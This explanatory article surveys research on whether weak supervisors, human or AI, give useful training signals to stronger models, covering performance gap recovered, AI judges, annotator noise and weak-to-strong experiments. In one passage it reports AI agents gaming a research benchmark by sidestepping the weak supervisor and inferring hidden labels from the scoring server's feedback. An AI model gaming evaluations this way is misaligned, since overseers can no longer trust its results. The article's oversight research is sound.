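# Do supervisors give informative training signals outside their own competence?

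## What makes a training signal informative?

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a very large body of text. This stage, called pre-training, gives it broad knowledge but does not reliably make it answer questions or follow instructions. Developers teach it to do both in a later stage, called post-training, which requires a supervisor to indicate which outputs are good. The supervisor can be a person, a pool of paid annotators, or another AI model. The model that learns from these signals is called the student.

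The arrangement works as long as the supervisor can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), a study from OpenAI, describes a case where it would fail. An assistant writes a million lines of complicated code, and no human can reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. A human supervisor could still mark the code "good" or "bad", but whether this would improve the student depends on what kind of mark the supervisor gives, how often it is wrong, and in what way.

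### Four kinds of signal

A label is an answer that the supervisor attaches to an input, such as "spam" for an email or a model solution to a sum. Developers use labels for supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a pre-trained model to make the labelled answer more probable. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the stage that teaches format and the basics of following instructions.

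A supervisor gives a preference by comparing two or more answers to the same request and picking the best one. Developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, so that it can score answers no human has read.

A reward is a score for the student's output. It can come from a reward model, a human grader, or an automatic check such as a comparison with a known answer. In reinforcement learning, the student writes many answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well.

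Teacher probabilities are the most informative of the four. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities of a supervisor model, called the teacher, or to imitate text the teacher has written. *On-Policy Distillation*, an explanatory article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, uses a maths problem to contrast distillation with reinforcement learning. A student that answers "21" and gets a low reward learns that 21 is wrong, but not whether its mistake was in the order of operations or the arithmetic. A teacher can grade every token leading to the answer.

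Matching probabilities requires a measure of mismatch, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same options,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log [P(x) / Q(x)].

KL divergence is zero when the teacher and student assign the same probabilities, and it is not symmetric. Suppose the teacher gives one word a probability of 0.9 and the only alternative 0.1, while the student gives each 0.5. The divergence is about 0.53 bits with the teacher as P (forward KL) and about 0.74 bits with the student as P (reverse KL). Forward KL penalises the student for giving too little probability to words that are likely under the teacher, while reverse KL penalises it for producing words that are unlikely under the teacher.

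Distillation also requires choosing inputs on which to query the teacher, and the distribution of those inputs is called the transfer distribution. In the older method, the teacher writes the training text, so the student practises only on situations that the teacher gets into. Thinking Machines Lab compares this to watching a grandmaster, whose brilliant moves come in positions a novice will rarely reach. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* calls these scores a dense reward because every token receives one.

 

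According to the same 2026 paper, the reason for the switch is that a student trained only on fixed teacher text suffers from "exposure bias", meaning it has never practised on the situations its own mistakes create. The drawback is that the teacher must now score a student prefix, which is the part of an answer the student has written so far, including any errors.

### Competence at doing and at judging

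A supervisor's competence is the set of inputs on which its own answers or judgements are reliably correct. That set depends on working conditions as well as skill. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), participants had five minutes to answer multiple-choice questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Four of the five participants scored 49% and the fifth scored 89%, so people can differ in competence even under the same time limit.

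Doing a task and judging it can also require different competence, and judging is often easier. Someone who can't write a sorting program can still run one and see whether the list comes out in order. Burns and colleagues note that many proposals for helping supervisors rely on this asymmetry. But it doesn't always hold. In their example of a million lines of code, the human can neither write the code nor check it.

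A supervisor that can solve a problem may still fail to penalise a wrong answer to it. Thinking Machines Lab gives an example from distillation, in which a student model answers a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The right answer is zero because the ice melts, but the student treats the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher solves the problem correctly on its own. When it scores the student's attempt, it heavily penalises the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning but does not penalise the wrong final answer. The teacher's probabilities measure how likely each token is given the text before it, and the student's earlier reasoning made the wrong answer entirely predictable.

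### Information, direction and benefit

People call a training signal informative when it is statistically related to the truth, when it points towards the truth, or when it improves the student. These three senses are easy to confuse, but a small calculation shows how much they differ.

Take yes/no questions where each answer is correct half the time, and a supervisor who is right with probability p, whichever answer is correct. Before seeing the label, an observer is missing exactly one bit of information about the answer. The label supplies

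I = 1 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits of it. At p = 0.95 this comes to about 0.71 bits, and at p = 0.55 to about 0.007. By this measure it takes around a hundred of the poorer labels to match one of the better ones. At p = 0.5 the label is a coin flip and carries nothing.

When p = 0.30, the label carries about 0.12 bits, some sixteen times as much as the label that is right 55% of the time. An observer who knows that this supervisor is usually wrong can reverse every label and be right 70% of the time. But a student trained simply to match the labels is pushed toward the wrong answer 70% of the time.

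A student that is good at finding patterns can become even less accurate than a poor supervisor. Suppose the supervisor's errors fall at random, regardless of what the questions are about. If the labels are right 55% of the time, they still favour the correct answer over many similar questions, and a student with enough examples can learn the majority pattern and score well above 55%. If the labels are right only 30% of the time, they favour the wrong answer, and the student can end up below 30%. The student cannot tell which case it is in from the labels alone, but it can by checking them against a few true answers. A supervisor who is right 30% of the time will agree with more than half of 25 known answers less than 2% of the time.

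Random errors do less harm than systematic ones, which recur predictably on inputs of a certain kind. For example, a supervisor might approve any proof that is long and confidently written. Adding more examples does not remove a systematic error, because the new examples repeat it, and a student can learn it as if it were part of the task. Burns and colleagues stress that a weak supervisor's errors are mostly systematic. They depend on the input, which makes them much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

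Average accuracy can hide this. If a supervisor answers 90 easy questions perfectly and guesses on 10 hard ones, its expected accuracy is 95%, and the formula above gives 0.71 bits per label. But the labels on the easy questions carry a full bit each, while those on the hard questions, the only ones relevant to supervision outside competence, carry none.

The remaining sense, benefit to the student, is the one that matters here. A signal is informative if it makes the student better at the true task than it would be without that signal. This depends on the student as well as the supervisor. Labels that are right 95% of the time may not help a student much if it already scores 97%. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a mathematical version. Its student can represent only some patterns, so it learns the part of the supervisor's error that fits those patterns and filters out the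 rest. The paper constructs two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the student can represent the largest component of the supervisor's error. The theory covers simplified, linear students and not the fine-tuning of a whole language model, but it is enough to show that a supervisor's accuracy alone does not determine how much it helps the student.

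### Without the signal, compared with what?

"Better than it would be without that signal" could be measured against several reasonable baselines. The table gives invented scores for one student on a set of hard questions, on which the supervisor scores 60.

| What the student trains on | Score on hard questions |
|---|---|
| No further training | 66 |
| Random labels on hard questions | 68 |
| The supervisor's labels on hard questions | 72 |
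| True labels on easy questions only | 74 |
| True labels on hard questions | 84 |

The supervisor's labels raise the student's score from 66 to 72, but the untrained student is a fair baseline only if it was given a decent prompt. A clumsy prompt would make any training look good, so *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses a highly optimised one for its baseline.

Training on random labels helps identify gains that do not depend on the supervisor's knowledge. Any training on the task shows the student what the questions look like and what form an answer should take, which accounts for 2 of the 6 points here. This control is important because some models have improved under reinforcement learning with random rewards. Gains from distillation can also be hard to interpret. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) lists three explanations for a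 gain in accuracy: the student acquired missing information, it made better use of what it already knew, or its response style changed in a way that did not require the teacher to be accurate.

The easy-labels row is the hardest test in the table. If a supervisor is competent on easy questions, a developer can always train on those alone and hope that the student generalizes to hard ones. In the invented case this gives 74, so the labels on hard questions are better than doing nothing but worse than clean labels on easy questions. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) includes nearly all of these comparisons: a plain prompt, a prompt containing examples with random labels, a classifier trained on a much easier labelled task, and a ceiling that uses the true labels.

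True labels on the hard questions show how much the student could have gained. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* distinguishes them from ordinary human labels, which helps because the two can differ. In one of the paper's human-labelled datasets, each item has a single annotator.

When a student is tested on a different domain from the one it was trained on, it may do badly because its labels were poor or because the material is unfamiliar. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) separates these causes for reward models by training another copy on true labels from the original domain and testing both copies on the new one. The copy trained naively on weak labels scored 1.15 points lower than the copy trained on true labels. With the paper's own method, the gap was 0.23 points. Much of the remaining gap between the student trained with that method and one trained directly on the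 new domain came from the change of domain, which better labels in the original domain would not have fixed.

### Performance gap recovered

Studies of weak-to-strong training, in which a more capable model learns from the labels of a less capable one, usually compress their results into one number. Burns and colleagues introduced it as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (true-label ceiling − weak supervisor).

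The student in the table has a PGR of (72 − 60) / (84 − 60) = 0.5, which means it covered half the distance between its supervisor's score and the score it would have reached with true labels. A PGR of 1 means the student did as well with weak labels as it would have with true ones. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiments on open models, points out that a student that imitates its supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes, gets a PGR of 0.

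PGR has a drawback here because it measures improvement over the supervisor, and the student may already be better than the supervisor before training. In the table, the student with no further training already has a PGR of (66 − 60) / 24 = 0.25. Had it started at 75, training on the supervisor's labels would have lowered its score by three points, and the PGR would still be 0.5. A positive PGR therefore shows that the student outperforms its supervisor, but not that it learned anything from the supervisor. This distinction matters more as models improve. Burns and colleagues found that for their largest models, a prompt with five correctly labelled examples did about as well as fine-tuning on many tasks, so these models already had much of the ability without much training.

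PGR is also not very informative when there is almost no gap to recover. EleutherAI dropped four of its 25 datasets because the supervisor, the student and the ceiling were all nearly perfect on them.

A high PGR can also be misleading. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, two of the researchers spent a week tuning existing methods on a chat-preference task and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents then reached 0.97 in five days. On the maths and coding tasks, though, the agents found ways to score well without using the weak supervisor. In maths they noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct, and in coding they ran the programs. Wen and colleagues therefore kept those two tasks out of the main search. A random-label control would expose such shortcuts, since a method that ignores the supervisor scores the same whatever the supervisor's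 labels are.

### Why the answers must be known, and withheld

All of these comparisons need true answers for the final scoring, but in the situation of interest nobody has them. Researchers therefore choose tasks whose answers they know and hide those answers from the supervisor. Burns and colleagues use a small model as a stand-in for a human supervising beyond their competence. Bowman and colleagues describe sandwiching, in which non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model that knows more than they do. The researchers use experts or an answer key only at the end, to mark the result.

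Li and Cai prove that unlabelled data, however plentiful, cannot in general replace the true answers. They describe two possible worlds in which the inputs, the supervisors' labels and the trained students are identical, and only the truth differs. A student trained on a given supervisor has a squared error 1 point higher than the supervisor's in one world and 3 points lower in the other. Any procedure that judges from the unlabelled data whether training helped will be wrong at least half the time in one of these worlds.

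Withholding the answers takes some care. Wen and colleagues removed the true labels from their agents' working environment and let them submit predictions to a remote server, which returned only a PGR. The agents worked out that they could infer a hidden label by changing one prediction and seeing whether the score rose. Human researchers can leak information in a milder way, by keeping whichever method happens to score best. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against the true labels many times during development, so they set aside their largest model and about half of their language tasks until the end.

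This approach has an unavoidable limitation. If researchers know the answers, some people can do the task, and the student's pre-training data may well include text by such people. Burns and colleagues warn that this could make the desired ability easier to elicit than it would be on tasks no human can do. Canavan and colleagues add that those tasks would have no answer key to reveal a failure, so a method could stop working without anyone noticing until the consequences appeared.

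## How well can supervisors judge what they cannot do?

Researchers can test a supervisor before anyone trains on its signals by asking it which answers are right and comparing its verdicts with an answer key. If judging answers were always easier than producing them, a supervisor could pass this test on problems it cannot solve, and supervision outside its competence would be much less worrying.

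### When checking is easier than solving

Finding the prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes trial and error, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives factorization and convex optimization as examples of this asymmetry. In a convex minimization problem, a proposed solution can come with a "dual certificate", a second set of numbers proving that the quantity being minimized can't go below a certain value. If the proposed solution reaches that value, the checker knows it is optimal without searching for a better one.

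These tasks are easy to check because a short procedure gives the right verdict even to someone who could never have found the answer. Many tasks have no such procedure. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about a business that leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. The business pays $3,000 at the start and $9,000 on 31 March in each of the next two years, and the question asks how this affects the accounts for 2023. The right expense is $7,875, because the accounting rule spreads the total of $21,000 evenly over 24 months, nine of which fall in 2023. An answer of $3,000, the cash paid that year, looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't know the rule. Recognizing the error requires knowing the rule, which is nearly enough to solve the problem.

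Judging a task is sometimes harder than doing it. In an experiment in *Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2025), 40 crowdworkers were right 97.3% of the time when they had to combine given facts into an answer, which took them about nine seconds. When they had to say whether a question was simple or complex, they were right only 67.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even though they had seen examples of both kinds.

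### AI judges without an answer key

Krumdick and colleagues tested whether an AI model can grade answers to questions it gets wrong itself. They took 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a standard test for chatbots, and worked with business and finance experts to write 160 new ones. Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Three analysts with finance degrees graded each response against a correct solution, and the researchers dropped the 13% of cases where the analysts reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then acted as judges. In the pairwise version of the task, a judge saw one right and one wrong response to the same question and had to pick the right one.

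The table gives each judge's agreement with the analysts as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It separates questions the judge could answer itself from those it could not. A reference is a model answer that the judge sees while grading.

| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Could answer, human reference | Could not answer, no reference | Could not answer, own reference | Could not answer, human reference |
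|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

If the right response is shown first in half of the cases, GPT-4o's kappas of 0.78 and 0.30 mean that it picked correctly about 89% of the time on questions within its competence and 65% of the time on those outside it. That is roughly 0.50 and 0.07 bits of information per verdict. Outside its competence, GPT-4o still favoured the right answer, though weakly, while Phi 4 did no better than chance.

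The judges did far better on questions they had got wrong once they had a human reference, which suggests that they mostly lacked the answer, not that these questions are harder for anyone to grade. Writing their own reference first helped all five judges on questions they could answer but none of them on the rest, where the reference was usually wrong. Whether a reference is right seems to matter much more than who writes it, since GPT-4o answers that people had checked worked about as well as human ones. A subtly wrong reference can be worse than none, because it leads judges to reject correct responses. In MT-Bench, 15 of the 40 references that came with the questions were wrong or inconsistent. The judges were also more likely to approve a wrong answer if they had written it, which could be a problem in any setup where supervisor and student resemble each other.

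Grading can be close to trivial when the judge has the answer. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), an AI judge that saw the target answers agreed with a human grader on 98% to 100% of short factual responses. Such high agreement is no evidence that the judge can grade well beyond its own knowledge without those answers. The models in the table are also old, and current ones would answer many more of these questions. That would move questions from the right-hand columns to the left, but it gives no reason to expect good verdicts on those that remain on the right.

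### Why a stronger model's mistakes are harder to catch

How well a judge does depends on more than whether it can solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the problem and the ability of the model that wrote the answer. They had 15 models, from a 2-billion-parameter one up to GPT-4o, solve 4,444 problems in maths, general knowledge and logical reasoning, 64 times each. They then chose eight answers per model and problem, half of them correct where possible, and had every model judge answers from all 15 without a reference answer. For each judge, they measured the true positive rate (the share of correct answers it accepts) and the true negative rate (the share of wrong answers it rejects).

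On harder problems, the judges accepted a smaller share of correct answers (the true positive rate), but difficulty had no consistent effect on the share of wrong answers they rejected (the true negative rate). The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results, so they rejected correct answers when their own solution was wrong. In 39.1% of false rejections on hard problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake.

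How often the supervisor caught wrong answers depended heavily on which model had written them. In maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The researchers used only problems on which every model had failed at least once, so the stronger model's errors didn't just come from harder questions. Their explanation is that weak models make easily visible errors, such as contradicting themselves, while a strong model is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason coherently to a wrong answer. When they had another AI model look for visible errors, it found fewer in the solutions of more capable models.

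Suppose half of a model's answers are right and the judge accepts 95% of those. If it rejects 68% of the wrong answers, 75% of the answers it accepts are right. If it rejects only 17% of the wrong answers, 53% of those it accepts are right, barely more than the 50% without a judge. This is discouraging for supervision outside the supervisor's competence, where the student is often stronger than the supervisor.

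Judges' own problem-solving ability mattered most on problems of medium difficulty, where their accuracy rose almost linearly with it. On hard maths problems, accuracy (weighting right and wrong answers equally) levelled off at around 65% after some initial gains. On hard reasoning problems, ability made no visible difference and judges did worse than chance, so their verdicts would be a worse training signal than random ones.

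AI judges in other tests have also been too lenient. Those in *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the AICET group at the National University of Singapore, accepted over 96% of correct outputs but caught under 25% of incorrect ones. If nine outputs in ten are correct, such a judge can be right almost 90% of the time while approving nearly everything. AI judges can also be too strict. In *NewsBench* (2026), an AI judge checking factual claims in news reports marked more of them false than human experts did. But when fact-checkers reviewed over 200 of these disagreements, they found that the AI judge was right or the claim was ambiguous in 60% of them. For example, one claim said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained.

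### Non-experts, experts and time

The experts in *NewsBench* also disagreed with each other considerably. Their agreement was 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, another scale on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Professional standing is not the same as competence, and some subjects may not allow much competence at all. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) draws on psychological research showing that experts look at a problem's underlying structure while novices look at its surface, but that expertise tends to fail in areas such as long-range political prediction.

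Time limits matter even for people with the right background. In *AirQA* (2025), three students with expertise in AI answered 98 questions about AI research papers. They had 20 minutes per question, could search the web but not use a language model, and scored 56.6% on average. All three had trouble finding the right papers, and two struggled with the terminology of particular subfields. Like the timed story-reading test by Bowman and colleagues, this tested answering rather than judging, but someone checking an answer about a paper also has to find the paper first.

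Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, compared experts and non-experts. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each read 25 requests from their own field and, for each request, chose the better of two answers, one from GPT-4o and one from the older GPT-3.5. Lay people recruited online did the same task, as did GPT-4 acting as a judge.

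| | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Experts agree with GPT-4 | 64% | 60% |
| Lay people agree with GPT-4 | 80% | 80% |

Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by four points and lowered its agreement with lay people by the same amount. With 25 requests per field these percentages are rough, and they measure shared preferences, not accuracy. The written explanations are more informative. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the reader what condition they probably had, based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems, and it tended to equate clarity with detail, while the experts wanted something short enough for a client to take in. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 agrees with lay people because lay people supplied much of the feedback used to train such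 models. If so, GPT-4 already judges answers with a gap in competence that it acquired from the lay people who supervised its training.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) found that an AI model's assessments of answers to a Polish legal qualification exam differed substantially from human assessments.

People also defer to AI more readily near the edge of their competence. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) selected the questions on which experts and an AI model disagreed most, ten within the experts' specialty and ten only close to it, and showed the experts the model's verdict, with its reasoning where available. The experts stood by their own judgement about equally often in both groups, but they were more willing to adopt the model's answer on topics only close to their specialty. That may well have corrected some mistakes, but it also means that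 AI assistance can replace a supervisor's judgement where that judgement is weakest.

A reference helps people grade as much as it helps models. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two authors graded answers to legal questions using the official answer and the relevant documents. The task required no specialized legal knowledge, and their agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa. A cheap annotator with a reliable answer key may therefore be a better supervisor than an expert without one, but only for questions that someone has already answered.

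### Ratings with no preference behind them

Many training signals are judgments of how helpful, appropriate or harmful an answer is, for which no answer key could exist. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, dispute developers' usual assumption that each annotator at least has an opinion and reports it. They cite decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, and gave nearly random answers when asked again months later.

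Annotators of AI training data sometimes give very different ratings when they judge the same thing more than once. In the PRISM dataset, one person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and the chatbot's standard greeting, as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version of it. Across pairs of requests with the same meaning, 16.7% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

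The researchers examined 44 cases from PRISM in which the same person rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. They attributed 57% of these to the person having no preference, as with the greeting, and 32% to preferences made up on the spot. For example, someone rating a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model may find it balanced one day and evasive the next. Because the sample included only inconsistent ratings, we can't use these shares to estimate how often ratings in general reflect no real preference.

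Unstable ratings do more damage when they lean in one direction, as they did in PluriHarms. The less consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. It is unclear whether the new verdicts are better. An annotator who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent, so some of the link between consistency and severity could come from how people use the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether this kind of filtering improves the reward models that developers train on such data.

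### What a judge is worth in evaluation

If a judge's mistakes can't be avoided, perhaps they can at least be measured and subtracted. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a new model is right. They have true labels for n of its answers and an AI judge's verdicts on many more. On the n answers with both, they can see how far the judge is off, and correct its average on the rest:

estimate = average judge score + average of (true score − judge score).

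The correction removes the judge's bias but is noisy because it is estimated from only n answers. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, then with unlimited verdicts, weighted in the best way, the estimate is as precise as one from n / (1 − ρ²) true labels.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can do better than this if it treats the scores as right-or-wrong marks and ignores the content of the questions. They also show that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the new model is right. Such a judge can at most halve the number of true labels that the developer needs.

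For example, suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right. The judge rejects all ten wrong answers but also ten right ones, so it agrees with the truth 90% of the time, the same as the model's accuracy. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, ρ², is about 0.44, and adding those verdicts makes 1,000 true labels as useful as 1,800. If the judge missed some wrong answers but rejected fewer right ones, the gain would be smaller at the same agreement rate. Dorner and colleagues show that the gain can be zero at any agreement rate below 100%. In their tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on MT-Bench, the best possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B.

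A judge's scores can be badly misleading if they are not corrected. Dorner and colleagues used the answers of Llama 3 70B, which gets 79% of MMLU right, as an answer key for ten leading models, and the resulting ranking was badly out of order. Yes/no questions show why most simply. If each model is right wherever the judge is right, and also on some questions the judge gets wrong, those extra correct answers are marked wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score.

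The theorem assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, so it doesn't apply to tasks like factorization. It also doesn't distinguish between parts of the test, though a judge may be reliable on one part and useless on another. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a method that accounts for the judge's error rates and can estimate them separately for different kinds of output.

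Evaluation requires precise scores because leading models often differ by only a few percentage points, but training mainly requires that right answers earn more approval than wrong ones. A judge approves right answers at its true positive rate and wrong ones at 1 minus its true negative rate, so it favours right answers whenever its true positive and true negative rates add up to more than 1. A judge that accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 17% of wrong ones is nearly worthless as a filter, but it still approves right answers 12 percentage points more often than wrong ones. If its errors are random, a large number of examples can make up for that small difference, and a student that already knows a good deal from pre-training may need only a weak signal.

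But evaluation has a safeguard that training on a judge's verdicts alone lacks. Evaluators can use the true labels to detect a useless judge, and the correction can then give its verdicts no weight. In training, the 12-point margin can also mislead, because it is an average over all wrong answers. The judge may approve one kind of wrong answer, such as a persuasive one, more often than right answers, and reinforcement learning would push the student towards that kind.

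## Can a strong student learn more than its weak supervisor knows?

A student can outperform its supervisor if pre-training has already given it most of what the task requires. Burns and colleagues base their case on this idea, arguing that a model that can write complicated code should also have some internal grasp of whether the code follows the user's instructions. If so, the supervisor doesn't need to teach it anything about code. In this process, which researchers call elicitation, the labels only have to show which of the many things the student could report about a program the developer wants, and labels with plenty of mistakes might still do that.

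The argument for the opposite result is equally simple. Fine-tuning trains the student to match the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones, so a capable student might just learn to copy its supervisor.

### The original experiments

Burns and colleagues tested this in 2023 on models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which used roughly ten million times as much pre-training compute as the smallest. Each experiment took three training runs. First, a small model, the weak supervisor, learned a task from true labels and then labelled examples it had not seen. Next, a large model, the student, trained on those labels. Finally, another copy of the large model trained on true labels to set a ceiling for the student's performance.

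The experiments used three kinds of task. The first was a collection of 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and science, all converted to yes/no questions. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model had to find the best move. The third was reward modelling, in which the model had to predict which of two chatbot answers a person had preferred, using data from the training of ChatGPT.

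| Task | PGR from plain fine-tuning on weak labels | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 0.2 even for the widest gaps between models, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 when the models are close in size | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | Around 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | No clear improvement |

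Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting, but the chess results show why that is not enough to call the labels informative. The models had seen chess games in pre-training and could solve some puzzles without any fine-tuning. Training on labels from much weaker supervisors sometimes made them worse than they had been before fine-tuning.

Results on the chess puzzles improved when the researchers used a chain of models instead of having the smallest model supervise the largest directly. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled new puzzles for the next, and so on up to the largest. This technique, called bootstrapping, helped only a little on the language datasets and not at all on reward modelling.

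The students also showed signs of the copying that the pessimistic argument predicts. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the training examples. Stopping when true accuracy peaked would have added about 0.15 to the PGR on the language datasets, but finding that peak requires true labels.

Another test supports elicitation more directly. The researchers trained a simple linear classifier on the student's internal activations, using true labels, to see how easily they could read the right answer from them. The classifier averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole student on true labels. When they first fine-tuned the student on weak labels and then trained the classifier in the same way, its accuracy rose to 78%, so the weak labels had made the right answer easier to read from the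 activations despite containing many errors.

### Letting the student disagree

If the student often knows better than its supervisor, it might help to let it overrule some of the labels. Burns and colleagues did this with an auxiliary confidence loss. For a yes/no question, let f be the student's probability of "yes", w the supervisor's, and h the student's own answer rounded to 1 or 0. The student minimizes

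L = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, h),

where CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a prediction that differs from its target. This is the same as training on a single blended target, (1 − α)w + αh.

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.2. Ordinary fine-tuning would pull the student towards 0.7. With blending, the student's answer rounds to 0, so at α = 0.75 the target is 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175, and training moves the student slightly further towards "no". The student would keep its answer even if the supervisor were right.

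Two details limit this danger. The weight α rises from 0 to its full value over the first fifth of training, which gives the student some time to learn the task from the labels. The cut-off for rounding also moves so that exactly half of the answers in each batch count as "yes". This keeps the student from drifting towards giving the same answer every time, but it requires knowing roughly how many answers should be "yes". Burns and colleagues consider it practical only for classification with a small number of categories, which excludes most of what people use chatbots for.

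With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. For smaller students it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. This is to be expected, because the method relies on the student's own predictions, and those of smaller students are less accurate.

### The weak result on reward modelling

Reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train assistants, gave the worst results. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that reinforcement learning from human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models unless researchers improve it.

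A partial remedy was to train the student, before it saw the weak labels, to predict the text of the conversations and all the candidate answers, without showing which answers people preferred. This added 0.1 to 0.2 to the PGR. Combined with stopping training at the best point, it brought the PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4. However, some of the answers may have come from people or stronger models, so the student could have gained some ability from the text itself.

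Burns and colleagues leave open why reward modelling went so badly. Pre-training may cover scientific facts and the sentiment of reviews much better than it covers the preferences of ChatGPT's annotators. The labels would then have less knowledge to elicit in reward modelling.

### Would it work with human supervisors?

The experiments use a small model in place of a human, and Burns and colleagues describe two ways this could make the results too optimistic. One is that a human supervisor could be much easier to copy than a small model, which would make copying a more likely outcome of training. A future model trained on enormous amounts of human writing will be very good at predicting what a person would say, including mistakes. The students in the experiments had no comparable practice at predicting the output of small models, and the larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors.

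The other is that human answers leak into the pre-training data. For instance, one of the language datasets consists of simple science questions, and the student had almost certainly read similar ones. A superhuman model might instead get its knowledge from reinforcement learning or from finding patterns that no person has written down.

Burns and colleagues tested the second worry on images. Their students were vision models that had learned from images without category labels. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark. A linear classifier on top of one student reached 60.7% when trained on AlexNet's labels, compared with 63.7% when trained on true labels. With a stronger student, the figures were 64.2% and 74.9%. The PGRs are 0.58 and 0.42, so the effect doesn't depend on the student having seen the answers in pre-training. But the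 test is fairly easy, because people can recognize everything in ImageNet and a linear classifier has limited room to learn AlexNet's particular mistakes.

Later work supports the idea that a student's ability to outperform its supervisor comes mostly from pre-training. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of snapshots saved during the pre-training of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo. Early snapshots did not outperform their weak supervisors, but later ones did, and the change was fairly abrupt. The ability also tended to be stronger in models that represented concepts as simple directions in their activations, which fits the linear classifier results above. This dependence on pre-training makes the leakage problem more pressing, because weak supervision apparently helps little on a task for which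 pre-training has not prepared the student.

### The replication on open models

EleutherAI repeated the language experiments, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. PGR was positive on all 21 datasets that had a gap to recover, so the basic effect is not limited to OpenAI's models.

The improvements were harder to reproduce. The confidence loss beat plain fine-tuning on 16 of the 21 datasets, but two statistical tests gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, too high to rule out luck. Burns and colleagues also saw little benefit at these model sizes, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result. EleutherAI then had the trained student relabel its training data and trained a fresh copy of the student on the new labels. Two rounds of this gave no consistent gain, and several methods based on the student's activations did worse than plain fine-tuning.

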